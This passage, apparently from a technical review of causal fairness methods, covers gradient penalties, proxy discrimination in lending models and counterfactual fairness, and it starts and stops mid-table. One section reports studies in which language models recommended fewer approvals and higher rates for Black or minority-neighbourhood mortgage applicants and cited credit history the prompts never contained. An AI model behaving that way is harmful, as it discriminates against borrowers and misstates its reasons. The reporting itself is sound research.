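| COMPAS | Asian | 0.092 | 0.018 | same model | same model |
| COMPAS | Native American | 0.059 | 0.011 | same model | same model |
| Law School | Gender | 0.0008 | 0.00002 | 95.50% | 95.39% |
| Law School | Race | 0.002 | 0.00001 | same model | same model |
| MEPS | Race | 0.02 | 0.002 | 86.27% | 86.04% |
| Adult | Race | 0.212 | 0.006 | 80.72% | 81.2% |
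| Adult | Gender | 0.321 | 0.005 | same model | same model |

The penalty clearly reduces the effect of the protected attributes, as intended. The reduction is smallest for COMPAS, where roughly a fifth to a third of the original effect remains. In the Law School data, the ordinary network hardly used race or gender directly, so there was little to remove.

The changes in accuracy are probably too small to interpret. The largest loss, on COMPAS, is about ten more people misclassified in a test set of roughly 1,230, and the results are reported without error ranges. The gain on Adult isn't evidence that fairness improves accuracy, because the same model also had priors for age, working hours and capital gains.

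Edström and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy on COMPAS, from 69% (with an interval of 67–70%) to 64% (63–66%) under the gradient penalty alone. They removed the direct effects of race, sex and age together, while Kancheti and colleagues removed only race. Age may account for much of the difference, since it strongly predicts re-offending.

The effect errors also need careful interpretation. Kancheti and colleagues estimate the effect with Chattopadhyay and colleagues' shortcut, which sets the other inputs to their averages, runs the network once for each value of the attribute, and adds a correction for the network's curvature. But a ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear in its inputs, so for logits the correction is zero almost everywhere and the estimate describes one average person. A more direct test would rescore each real form with the race field changed and report the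 full spread of differences.

### Wrong priors and a comparison with other fairness methods

The large race effects that reduced accuracy on MEPS were slopes of −2, 2 and 3. If the slopes apply to logits, a slope of 2 multiplies a person's odds by about seven. The test shows that effects this large fit the data badly, but it doesn't show whether a small effect would fit at least as well as none.

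A second experiment used artificial data in which the true slope was 2. Accuracy was highest, at 87.6%, when the prior had the correct slope, compared with 87.0% for the ordinary network. But a prior slope of 1.6 gave 86.35%, lower than the 86.95% for a slope of 1, although 1.6 is closer to the true slope. Accuracy is therefore a noisy guide to whether a prior is true, even in artificial data.

The only comparison with established fairness methods uses the Boston Housing dataset, where the task is to predict whether homes in an area are worth more than average. Kancheti and colleagues required that two inputs, the proportion of Black residents and the percentage of residents with "lower status", have zero direct effect. The established methods, Exponentiated Gradient and Grid Search, both retrain a classifier on reweighted data until it meets a group fairness criterion.

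| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Effect of proportion Black | Effect of "lower status" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.23% | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| CREDO | 86.27% | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Exponentiated Gradient | 77.50% | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Grid Search | 86.50% | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap in favourable predictions between groups. Exponentiated Gradient reduced it the most, but also lowered accuracy by almost 11 points and increased the direct effect of the proportion of Black residents. A method can thus make group rates more equal by using race more, as one would expect if it has to offset differences in the other inputs.

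CREDO removed the first effect but left 0.23 of the second, well above the target of zero. The test set was also small, at about 100 of the dataset's 506 rows, so CREDO and the ordinary network differ by only about two correct predictions. Ranking the methods on this basis would be unwise.

### Ratios that look too far from 1

Kancheti and colleagues also report disparate impact, which they define as

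P(Ŷ = 1 | do(T = t)) / P(Ŷ = 1 | do(T = t′)),

where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable outcome, t is the disadvantaged group and t′ is the advantaged group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Dataset | Attribute | Ordinary network | CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | Gender | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Law School | Race | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| MEPS | Race | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| COMPAS | African American | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS | Asian | 0.95 | 0.84 |
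| COMPAS | Native American | 0.63 | 0.82 |

They conclude that CREDO outperforms the ordinary network. Five of the six ratios rise, but the one for African Americans rises only slightly, and the one for Asian defendants falls from 0.95 to 0.84.

These numbers seem inconsistent with the formula. If do(T = t) means changing the race field and nothing else, a network with almost no direct effect should have a ratio very close to 1. In the Law School data, CREDO's effect error for race is 0.00001. Suppose the network admits 95% of applicants when the field is set to the advantaged value. A ratio of 0.94 would mean that it admits only about 89% when the field is set to the other value, so a change of around 0.00001 in the average applicant's output would have to reverse six decisions in 100.

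The formula could instead refer to a total effect, which also includes race's effects through other variables. Calculating that requires a causal graph, and Kancheti and colleagues say they don't have one for these datasets and can compute only direct effects.

Judging from the figures, the ratios most likely compare the favourable rates of the actual groups, which is the usual meaning of disparate impact. If so, the table measures how close each network comes to demographic parity and provides no evidence about interventions. The remaining gaps would then come largely from other inputs, such as test scores or prior offences.

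It would also help explain the Asian group's fall. The ordinary network's direct use of race could have been offsetting a difference that came through other inputs, and removing that use would expose the difference. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. ProPublica, the news organisation that assembled the COMPAS data, counted only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants among the 6,172 people. A test set containing a fifth of the data would include about six of the Asian defendants, so one or two changed predictions could account for the whole fall. The apparent gain for Native Americans is just as uncertain.

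### Controlling what the other inputs do

CREDO's penalty limits the slope for race, but the network can still change how it uses the other inputs. Edström and colleagues show the result in simulated data, where the true outcome had a slope of −1 for the protected attribute and slopes of 1 for two other inputs correlated with it. Under a strong gradient penalty, the first slope went to zero, as intended, but the other two fell to around 0.5. The network had used the correlated inputs to recover part of the protected attribute's effect, much as it would have if the protected column had been missing.

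They therefore add another penalty, which grows as the slopes for permitted inputs move away from those of the ordinary network. On COMPAS, the permitted inputs were prior offences and the degree of the charge.

| Network | Accuracy | Size of forbidden slopes | Change in permitted slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on forbidden slopes only | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Second penalty added, low weight | 65% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
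| Second penalty added, equal weight | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can ignore the protected attribute and still use a permitted input correctly only if the attribute and the input don't interact in their effect on the expected outcome. Suppose an extra $10,000 of income raises the chance of repayment by five percentage points for Black applicants and two for white applicants with otherwise identical forms. A score that ignores race has to give income the same slope for both groups, so the slope will be wrong for at least one of them.

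Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), who worked at the credit agency Experian, had approached the same problem differently in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization*. Despite the title, their definition of fairness concerns the controlled direct effect, not the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues. Their model never receives the protected attribute as an input, so it has no slope with respect to that attribute to penalize, but it could still learn the attribute's direct effect on the outcome through the other inputs.

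The method relies on the propensity score, which is the probability that a person belongs to the protected group given the other inputs. For a lender, it measures how closely an application resembles those of Black applicants. Among people with the same score, both groups have, on average, the same mix of other inputs, so comparing the groups isolates the direct effect. The method has three parts.

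1. Before training, a regression on past outcomes estimates how repayment varies with the propensity score and with group membership. Splitting the group difference evenly gives a "fair" target from which the direct effect has been taken out.
2. At each training step, the same kind of regression describes the model's current scores.
3. A penalty grows if the scores differ between groups at the same propensity score, or if they vary more steeply with the propensity score than the fair target does.

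The second half of that penalty probably matters more. If the propensity score is exact, a score calculated only from the other inputs can't differ on average between groups with the same propensity score. But a model that has learned to mark down forms typical of Black applicants will produce scores that fall too steeply as the propensity score rises, which the penalty can detect.

The training loss is (1 − λ) times the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty, and Di Stefano and colleagues raised λ in steps from 0 to 0.975. In artificial data, the weights on pure proxies, which had no effect of their own on the outcome, shrank towards zero. On Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, the accuracy of a model built from decision trees fell from about 85% to 83%, while the gap in favourable predictions fell from 10 points to 6. CREDO's penalty would not work on such a model, because a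 decision tree's output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

The most relevant test for lending used Experian's records of 71,809 customers, with age as the protected attribute, split at 50. For the tree model, the gap in approval rates between the two age groups fell from 28 percentage points to 9. Precision, here the share of approved customers who did not default, fell from 96% to 89%. The default rate among approved customers therefore rose from 4% to 11%, an increase few lenders would consider small, although Di Stefano and colleagues describe the performance losses across their experiments as small. A simpler logistic regression changed much less, perhaps because it was too limited to reconstruct the effect of age from the other 58 inputs. Its precision fell from 86% to 85% and its approval gap from 5 points to 4.

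## Lending: how proxies take over when race is removed

A model that can't use the race field may rely on postcode instead. Long before machine learning, banks practised redlining, refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods and so to the racial groups who lived there, sometimes without intending to. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, quotes a White House report's concern that big data could be used to "digitally redline" people, including borrowers. A lender can unintentionally produce a redlining model by training it on old decisions and leaving out race.

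### From race to postcode in an interest-rate model

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how this happens with a small model of interest rates. Suppose clerks have set past rates by the formula

y = β₀ − x₁ − z,

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's salary relative to the average, and z is race, coded +1 for white applicants and −1 for everyone else. At the same salary, a white applicant pays two percentage points less than anyone else. The form also contains a postcode score, x₂, which is higher in wealthier areas. The clerks ignored it, but it has a correlation of r with race.

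To keep the arithmetic simple, let the two groups be the same size, let salary be unrelated to race and postcode, and let all three variables have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The lender fits a model of the form β₀ − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂ − cz to the clerks' rates by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimize the mean squared error. That error is

(1 − b₁)² + b₂² − 2r(1 − c)b₂ + (1 − c)².

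With no constraint, the best weights are b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and c = 1, which reproduce the clerks' formula exactly. A zero direct effect of race means c = 0. The error is then (1 − b₁)² + b₂² − 2rb₂ + 1, which is smallest when b₁ = 1 and b₂ = r. The fitted model is

ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂.

A lender that deleted the race column before fitting would minimize the same expression and get the same formula. If the constraint instead fixes the race weight at any nonzero value c, the best postcode weight is r(1 − c), so the postcode weight rises by r for every unit the race weight falls.

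If r = 0.6, the average postcode score is 0.6 for white applicants and −0.6 for the others. Multiplying the difference of 1.2 by the weight of 0.6 gives an average gap in interest rates of 0.72 points, or 2r², compared with 2 points under the clerks. So the constraint removes almost two thirds of the gap, but the rest now depends on where people live. Two white applicants with the same salary but postcode scores of 1 and −1 would pay rates 1.2 points apart, although the clerks charged them the same rate.

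Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, which occurs when removing the protected attribute changes the influence of another input associated with it. It requires only an association, so it can occur whether race affects where people live or the two have a common cause.

A longer form makes the problem worse because it can include several proxies for race. r² is then the share of the variation in race that the proxies explain together. If they explain 90% of it, the gap is 1.8 points, nearly as large as the gap the clerks produced.

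### Why a zero direct effect amounts to unawareness

The same thing happens in a network of any size. Suppose a lender trains a network on complete forms and fully enforces a zero direct effect, so that the score never changes with the race field. Setting that field to 0 on every form would leave every score unchanged, and a network whose race field is always 0 is equivalent to one without a race field. Any network without a race field also satisfies the constraint. The lender therefore chooses from the same set of functions, with the same loss, whether it enforces the constraint or deletes the column, so the best function is the same in both cases.

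Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs is called unawareness. A gradient penalty with a finite weight leaves a slight direct dependence on the attribute, and training may produce slightly different networks in the two cases, but strengthening the penalty only moves the network closer to unawareness. The small accuracy losses under CREDO are therefore probably close to those from deleting the protected columns. A lender that wants only a zero direct effect gains very little by recording race to train with a penalty.

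Research on insurance pricing has a general formula for what an unaware model learns. Let f(x, z) be the best prediction from the whole form, including race. As *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) explains, the best prediction without race is

g(x) = Σ f(x, z)·P(z | x),

where the sum runs over the possible races and P(z | x) is the probability of each race given the rest of the form. The unaware model in effect guesses the applicant's race and charges accordingly. In the interest-rate example, the guess is 0.6x₂. A flexible network can guess slightly better than a straight line. If postcode scores follow a bell curve within each group, its gap would be about 0.76 points instead of 0.72.

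The formula also shows when proxies don't pick up any influence from race. If the clerks had ignored race, f(x, z) would be the same for every z, the guess would make no difference, and the postcode weight would be zero. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an insurance example where the best price is the same with or without the protected attribute, so unawareness is harmless however closely the other inputs track that attribute.

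An auditor can test for substitution by adding race back into the regression and checking whether the other weights change. In the interest-rate example, the postcode weight would fall from 0.6 to zero. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) traces this test to a 2007 investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission, which examined whether credit-based insurance scores acted as proxies for race and neighbourhood income in models of car insurance claims. The test is much easier to run on a regression than on a network, which has no single weight for postcode.

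### Averaging race out of a finished model

The alternative is for the lender to let the model use race during training and remove it afterwards. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed this in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* for statistical models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service.

1. It fits the full model to past records, with race as an input. In the example, this recovers β₀ − x₁ − z, with no weight on postcode.
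2. For each new applicant, it runs the model once for each race and averages the results, weighting each race by its share of the population. With two equal groups, the two values of z cancel and the rate is β₀ − x₁.

The second step doesn't require the new applicant's race, because everyone gets the same average over races. For a linear model, it comes to the same thing as entering the average value of z on every form. In general, the averaged score is

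h(x) = Σ f(x, z)·P(z).

This score differs from the unaware score only in using P(z), the share of each race in the population, instead of P(z | x), so it no longer infers the applicant's race from the rest of the form. Lindholm and colleagues introduced the same formula in insurance as the "discrimination-free" price.

Grabowicz and colleagues call the averaged model a marginal interventional mixture, because it averages over interventions that set race to values drawn from the whole population. They prove that it preserves the influence of the other inputs taken together. If an applicant's salary and postcode change, the change in the averaged score equals the average, over races, of the change in the full model's score. The second penalty of Edström and colleagues, which keeps permitted slopes close to those of an ordinary network, serves much the same purpose during training.

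Averaging can't capture interactions between race and the other inputs. In the earlier example, extra income raised repayment by five percentage points for Black applicants and two for white applicants. Averaging over two equal groups would give everyone an increase of 3.5 points, which is too low for Black applicants and too high for white applicants.

The lender also has to choose the weights. Putting all the weight on z = 1 treats everyone as white, which lowers every rate in the example by one point. Grabowicz and colleagues prefer population shares because any single reference group is arbitrary and because, in linear models, the shares give predictions at least as accurate. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) instead builds an insurance price from its sensitivity to the protected attribute. In an example with men and women, that price rises with the policyholder's riskiness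 and eventually exceeds even the best estimate for men, the riskier group. Different ways of removing an attribute from a finished model can therefore give different prices.

### How averaging performed on real data

Grabowicz and colleagues first used simulated data in which the protected attribute affected the outcome, and raised the attribute's correlation with one other input from 0 to 1. As the correlation rose, the unaware model, which leaves out the protected attribute, relied more on that input. The averaged model continued to rely on it as much as the full model did, and had a smaller gap between groups in favourable outputs than the unaware model.

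They then tested logistic regressions on three real datasets: COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, and the German Credit and Adult datasets with sex. The averaged model's predictions didn't depend on the protected attribute, and it kept the influence of the two inputs most correlated with that attribute, which in COMPAS were age and the number of prior offences. Most of the other fairness methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one correlated input, and they were significantly less accurate.

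This is weak evidence about race in lending. German Credit is the only lending dataset of the three, but its protected attribute is sex, and the researchers kept only its numeric fields. In COMPAS, they exaggerated the racial bias by deleting the records of 500 African Americans who had not re-offended. If the test records came from the same altered data, high accuracy there partly reflects agreement with a bias the researchers added. Pope and Sydnor's data came from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers for re-employment services, so it isn't direct evidence about credit either.

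### Lost accuracy and real risk

One objection to averaging is that it gives up accuracy. The unaware model is by construction the most accurate model on past records that doesn't use race, so an averaged model can at best match it there. The interest-rate example shows the size of the loss and why it may not matter. The last two columns give the mean squared error, first against the clerks' rates and then against the rates they would have set without the race term.

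| Model | Formula | Average gap | Error against clerks' rates | Error against rates without the race term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | β₀ − x₁ − z | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Race dropped, or zero direct effect | β₀ − x₁ − 0.6x₂ | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Race averaged out | β₀ − x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging is the most accurate of the three at reproducing what the clerks would have decided without discriminating, although it is the least accurate at reproducing what they did decide. Its lower accuracy on the records is therefore a weak objection when those records are past decisions.

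The argument against banning postcode is stronger when the records show who repaid, because some of the weight on postcode may reflect real risk. Suppose loans in poorer areas do default more often, and the correct formula is β₀ − x₁ − 0.3x₂ − z. An unaware model would give postcode a weight of 0.9, with 0.3 for its own effect and 0.6 because it stands in for race. Averaging keeps the 0.3 and discards the 0.6, while banning postcode along with race discards both. The mean squared errors are 0.64 for the unaware model, 1 for the averaged model and 1.45 for the ban. This fits Pope and Sydnor's claim that their method keeps accuracy that an outright ban on contentious variables would lose.

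The case is harder when the race term reflects real risk, as in the earlier example of savings that the form left out. The 0.6 that postcode picks up from race then helps the lender predict who will repay, and averaging removes it. The averaged model would charge one group a point too little for its risk and the other a point too much. Someone who thinks borrowers shouldn't pay for the effects of past discrimination may accept this, but it will cost a lender money if its competitors don't average.

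Averaging can also remove too little, because it removes only what training has attributed to race itself. Suppose the clerks had redlined, using the formula β₀ − x₁ − x₂. The full model would put all the weight on postcode and none on race, so there would be nothing to average out. The finished model would reproduce the clerks' redlining exactly, with a gap of 1.2 points.

In a segregated city, the effects of race and postcode may be hard to separate. The uncertainty in their fitted weights is proportional to 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between race and postcode. At r = 0.6 the uncertainty is 1.25 times its value with no correlation, and at r = 0.95 it is 3.2 times. In the second case, a lender would need about ten times as many records to estimate the weights as precisely as with no correlation. The method is therefore least reliable in the places where redlining would be most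 effective.

### Racial gaps in mortgage decisions

The example assumes that the clerks discriminated, but researchers dispute how much discrimination affects real mortgage decisions. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data that include credit scores. Observable risk factors explained most of the racial gaps in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors they couldn't observe directly explained at least some of the remainder. They concluded that differential treatment plays a smaller part than earlier research had suggested.

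Their study also covers automated underwriting systems that never receive the applicant's race, so race has no direct effect on their decisions. These systems still approved minority applicants less often than white ones, as one would expect given that minority applicants had lower credit scores and more debt relative to their assets. But we can't tell from the gap alone whether the systems weight those inputs correctly for risk or use them partly as proxies for race.

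Other studies find more unequal treatment. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* compares minority borrowers with otherwise identical white borrowers at the same bank, and even with the same loan officer, and finds gaps in access to loans but almost none in cost. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the access gaps were smaller and the cost gaps slightly larger. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending*, which uses US mortgage records from 2018 to 2023, finds that Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently get worse terms after controls for the loan, the borrower and the region. The public version of those records has no credit scores, so differences in credit risk could explain some of the gap in a study that uses it.

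If Bhutta and colleagues are right, the race term in recent mortgage decisions is small, so proxies have little to take over when a lender trains a model on those decisions without race. That reasoning doesn't apply to models trained on repayment, where race may stand in for omitted variables such as savings.

### Language models as underwriters

Language models learn associations between race, names and places from large amounts of text, so they can introduce proxies for race even when a lender's own records contain no discrimination. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications three credit scores and two races, making 6,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments, the researchers replaced the stated race with a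 name that most survey respondents perceived as Black or white, or with whichever city in the state had the largest or smallest share of Black residents.

| Racial cue in the prompt | Fewer approvals (percentage points) | Higher interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | 0.3 (not statistically significant) | 0.06 |

Stating that an applicant was Black lowered the approval rate about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score. Names had 15% to 29% of the effect of stated race, and the gaps were larger for applicants with low credit scores. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that names and cities may also be associated with real risk, although the prompts already included credit score, income and debts. They ran a version of the main experiment on eight models from three companies, and all eight recommended higher interest rates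 for Black applicants. Those models were available in April 2024, and lenders today would use much newer ones.

Another part of the project comes closer to testing the effect of hiding race. In slides for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report on 1,000 loans with known credit scores and repayment histories. When race was withheld, the model still recommended rates that were on average 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers. After controlling for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, the difference was 0.06 points and no longer statistically significant. When race was disclosed, the difference was 0.43 points after the same controls. So withholding race worked quite well when the prompt contained little beyond standard financial fields.

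The slides describe Black and white borrowers as having similar delinquency rates, which would mean that the extra 0.43 points had no basis in risk. But the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence of similar rates. The difference after controls was −2.5 percentage points with a standard error of 4.3, against an average delinquency rate of 9.7%, so the true difference could be substantial in either direction.

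The gaps can be much larger when the prompt includes the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues tested four models and never put race in the prompt, so its direct effect was trivially zero. Yet averaged over states and groups, Llama-3.1-8B denied applications from minority neighbourhoods 12 percentage points more often than the same applications with a mostly white neighbourhood. The gap was 8.8 points for a finance-adapted version of Llama, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and under 1 for Mistral-7B.

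The models' stated reasons for denial also changed. Among New York applications that Llama-3.1-8B denied in both versions, the stated reasons included collateral in 39.7% of cases when the neighbourhood was majority-Hispanic and 25.4% when it was mostly white, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. This difference could be defended on the grounds that location affects what a house will sell for. The finance model's stated reasons included credit history more often for majority-Black neighbourhoods in Georgia (52.6% against 45.9%), which can't be defended that way because the prompts contained no credit history.

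Telling a model to ignore race had mixed results. Bowen and colleagues added an instruction to "use no bias" to the prompts that stated race. This eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Agarwal and colleagues told their models that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the gap for Qwen2.5-7B rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.6. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner widened its gap to 14.1 points. A stated race may be easier to disregard than a neighbourhood that also carries financial information. However, the two studies used different models, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't use the chat format their models had been trained on.

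Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found no gap in approvals. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white, and tested them mainly on Google's Gemma-3-12B. They repeated their core tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gaps in the neighbourhood audit.

Two differences between the studies could explain this. First, a name is a weaker cue than a field that gives the percentage of minority residents. Second, Tripathy and Buckmann's prompts included a credit score, while those of Agarwal and colleagues did not. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because they had little financial information. Rerunning the neighbourhood prompts with credit scores added would show how much of the 12-point gap comes from the missing information.

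## Removing indirect influence as well

A lender that stops using the race field removes only part of race's influence. In the loan model with postcode and income, race lowered the score by 16 points, and 12 remain after the lender deletes the race term. To remove them, the lender needs a causal graph that shows how race affects the other fields, and it has to decide which of those effects are acceptable.

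### Resolving variables and proxies

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of its male applicants and 34% of its female applicants. Makhlouf and colleagues recount that the rates within departments were about the same. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, so gender affected admission through the choice of department. We can't tell from the admission records alone whether that counts as discrimination, because someone has to judge whether the choice of department is a fair reason for the gap.

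Kilbertus and colleagues use this case to introduce resolving variables. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. An output shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path runs from the protected attribute to the output without passing through a resolving variable. Berkeley's gap is therefore acceptable if department is a resolving variable, but the same records show unresolved discrimination if it isn't.

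Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical viewpoint, because it treats every path as a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. If there are no resolving variables, the rule forbids every path, which makes it a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the rule is a causal counterpart of equalized odds.

The benevolent viewpoint allows every path except those that pass through a variable labelled as a proxy, such as a name, a visual feature or the language a person speaks at home. One practical reason for working with proxies is that it is easy to change the name on a form but hard to say what an intervention on someone's race would be.

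The two viewpoints can disagree about the same lender. Suppose a sceptic treats income as resolving, while a benevolent observer treats the race field and the postcode as proxies.

| Path from race to the score | Points | Sceptical lender | Benevolent lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race field | 4 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Postcode | 2 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Income | 5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Postcode, then income | 5 | Allowed | Forbidden |

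The two lenders disagree only about income that is low because the applicant lives in a poor area. The sceptical lender can simply score people on income, which leaves a gap of 10 points. The benevolent lender can't do this, because income carries some of the effect of postcode.

### Cancelling the effect of postcode

Kilbertus and colleagues give a procedure for the benevolent lender's problem. Let A be race, P the postcode index, X income and R the score. N_P and N_X are noise terms, and the constants are left out:

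P = α_P·A + N_P

X = α_X·A + β·P + N_X

R = λ_P·P + λ_X·X

The lender chooses λ_P and λ_X. The score is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution is the same under do(P = p) for every value p.

1. Intervene on postcode by replacing the first equation with P = p.
2. Substitute the equation for income into the score, which gives R = (λ_P + λ_X·β)p + λ_X(α_X·A + N_X).
3. Require that R not depend on p. Since p appears only in the first term, this means λ_P + λ_X·β = 0.
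4. Train the model under that constraint. The score becomes R = λ_X(X − β·P), with only λ_X left to fit.

In the loan model, β is 0.5, so with λ_X = 1 the score is income minus half the postcode index. Moving an applicant to a postcode 10 index points wealthier raises their income by 5 and lowers the postcode term by 5, so the score stays the same. The white applicant scores 50 − 30 = 20 and the Black applicant scores 40 − 25 = 15. The remaining 5-point gap comes from the effect of race on income at a given postcode, which the benevolent lender allows.

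To achieve this, the lender has to keep the postcode field rather than delete it, and give it a negative weight to offset the information about postcode contained in income.

The lender also needs the causal effect of postcode on income. Regressing income on postcode alone gives a biased estimate because race affects both. If the two groups are the same size and the noise in the postcode index has a standard deviation of 10, the estimated slope is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The lender would then over-correct and penalize people for living in wealthier areas. Adding race to the regression gives the right slope if nothing else affects both postcode and income. The lender needs applicants' race to estimate β, but not to score new applicants.

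A sceptical lender may need race for scoring too. Suppose the lender accepts education as a resolving variable but not the rest of race's effect on income:

E = 14 − A + noise

X = 5 + 3E − 5A + noise

E is years of education and X is again income. The part of X to remove is −5A, so a score that gives income a weight of λ_X must give the race field a weight of +5λ_X to cancel it. With λ_X = 1, the average white applicant scores 47 and the average Black applicant scores 39 + 5 = 44. The remaining 3-point gap comes from education. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that without the race field, the only obvious way to meet the constraint is to set λ_X to zero. That discards all of income, including the part that comes from education.

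Their paper has no experiments, and both procedures assume that the graph is right.

### CREDO's penalty on the total effect

Kancheti and colleagues extend the same idea to neural networks. CREDO's penalty for direct effects uses ∂f/∂t, the slope of the output f with respect to the constrained input t. The penalty for total effects replaces this with the total derivative

∂f/∂t + Σ (∂f/∂z)(dz/dt),

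where the sum runs over the mediators z. Each term multiplies the network's sensitivity to a mediator by the mediator's own response to t. That response includes effects through earlier mediators. In the loan model, income responds to race by −5 directly and by 0.5 × (−10) = −5 through postcode, so dz/dt for income is −10. The total derivative with respect to race is then

−4 + 0.2 × (−10) + 1 × (−10) = −16,

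which matches the 16-point gap.

If t is postcode and income is the only mediator, the total derivative is λ_P + λ_X·β, and setting it to zero gives Kilbertus and colleagues' constraint again. A zero total effect can require a large direct effect. If t is race and the other weights stay as they are, the race field's weight must rise from −4 to +12. The lender then adds 12 points for Black applicants to offset their lower incomes and poorer postcodes, and both applicants score 62.

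Kancheti and colleagues compute dz/dt by fitting a linear regression for each mediator on its causes before they train the network. They need to know which inputs are mediators and how these affect one another, and they must assume that no unrecorded variable affects both the constrained input and a mediator.

They tested the total-effect penalty on simulated data from published networks whose graphs are known. In one of these, SANGIOVESE, which models grape growing, the task was to predict whether the yield would be above average. The penalty's target was the true total effect, which was small but not zero for potassium and polyphenols. The error in the classifier's total effect fell from 0.303 to 0.016 for potassium and from 0.325 to 0.008 for polyphenols, while accuracy fell from 82.95% to 82.10%.

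This shows that the penalty can work when the graph is correct. It was an easy case because the simulation and the regressions for the mediators were both linear. On the fairness datasets, Kancheti and colleagues had no causal graph and constrained only direct effects.

They nevertheless describe a zero direct effect as close to "no proxy discrimination in expectation", a condition from Kilbertus and colleagues. It requires the average output to be the same under do(T = t) for every value t. But do(T = t) also changes everything that T causes, so the condition concerns the total effect. In the loan model, the total effect is still 12 points when the direct effect is zero.

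In general, the two conditions agree only if the attribute affects no other input. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise prove that leaving a proxy out of the model is enough to remove its influence if the proxy affects none of the other inputs. This assumption is plausible for the name on a form, but much less so for race, which affects where people live and what they earn.

### Predicting from what race did not cause

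Kusner and colleagues avoid cancellation by choosing different inputs. If a model uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, called its non-descendants in the causal graph, then the model is counterfactually fair, meaning that each person's prediction would be the same had their attribute been different. A loan form may contain few such variables, so they describe three levels of modelling, each with stronger assumptions than the last.

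- Level 1 uses only recorded non-descendants.
- Level 2 assumes that an unrecorded factor, such as a student's knowledge, helps to cause the recorded variables, and infers a probability distribution over its values for each person.
- Level 3 assumes an exact equation for each variable and uses the noise term, which is what remains of the variable after subtracting the effect of the protected attribute.

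For Level 2, the training recipe has three steps.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of the unrecorded factor from its distribution, given the person's recorded data and protected attribute.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome from those values and any recorded non-descendants.
3. For a new person, draw values in the same way and average the model's predictions.

In the earlier income model, M = 50 − 10A + U, a Level 3 lender could use the score 1 + 0.02U. As shown there, this equals 0.02M + 0.2A, so the recipe gives the same score as cancelling the effect of race on income, and it also needs race as an input.

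Kusner and colleagues show that ordinary regression sometimes produces this cancellation without an explicit constraint. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively. An insurer that leaves race out and predicts accidents from car colour alone will unfairly overcharge that group. If it adds race to a linear regression, the weight on race exactly offsets the group's preference for red, and the prediction depends only on aggressiveness. This fails if race affects the outcome itself, because the weight on race then includes that effect too.

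Cancellation and the Level 3 recipe can also give different scores. Suppose discrimination both lowers and compresses Black applicants' incomes, so that M is 50 + U for a white applicant and 40 + 0.5U for a Black applicant. The score 0.02M + 0.2A still has an average total effect of zero, but someone with U = 10 would score 1.2 if white and 1.1 if Black. CREDO's total-effect penalty would not detect this difference if its income regression used the same race slope of −10 for everyone. A Level 3 lender with the right equations would calculate U as 2(M − 40) for Black applicants, and so give this person the same score either way.

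### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from the entrance test (LSAT) and earlier grades (GPA), with race and sex as protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affect both LSAT and GPA, so Level 1 had no inputs to use.

| Model | Inputs | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
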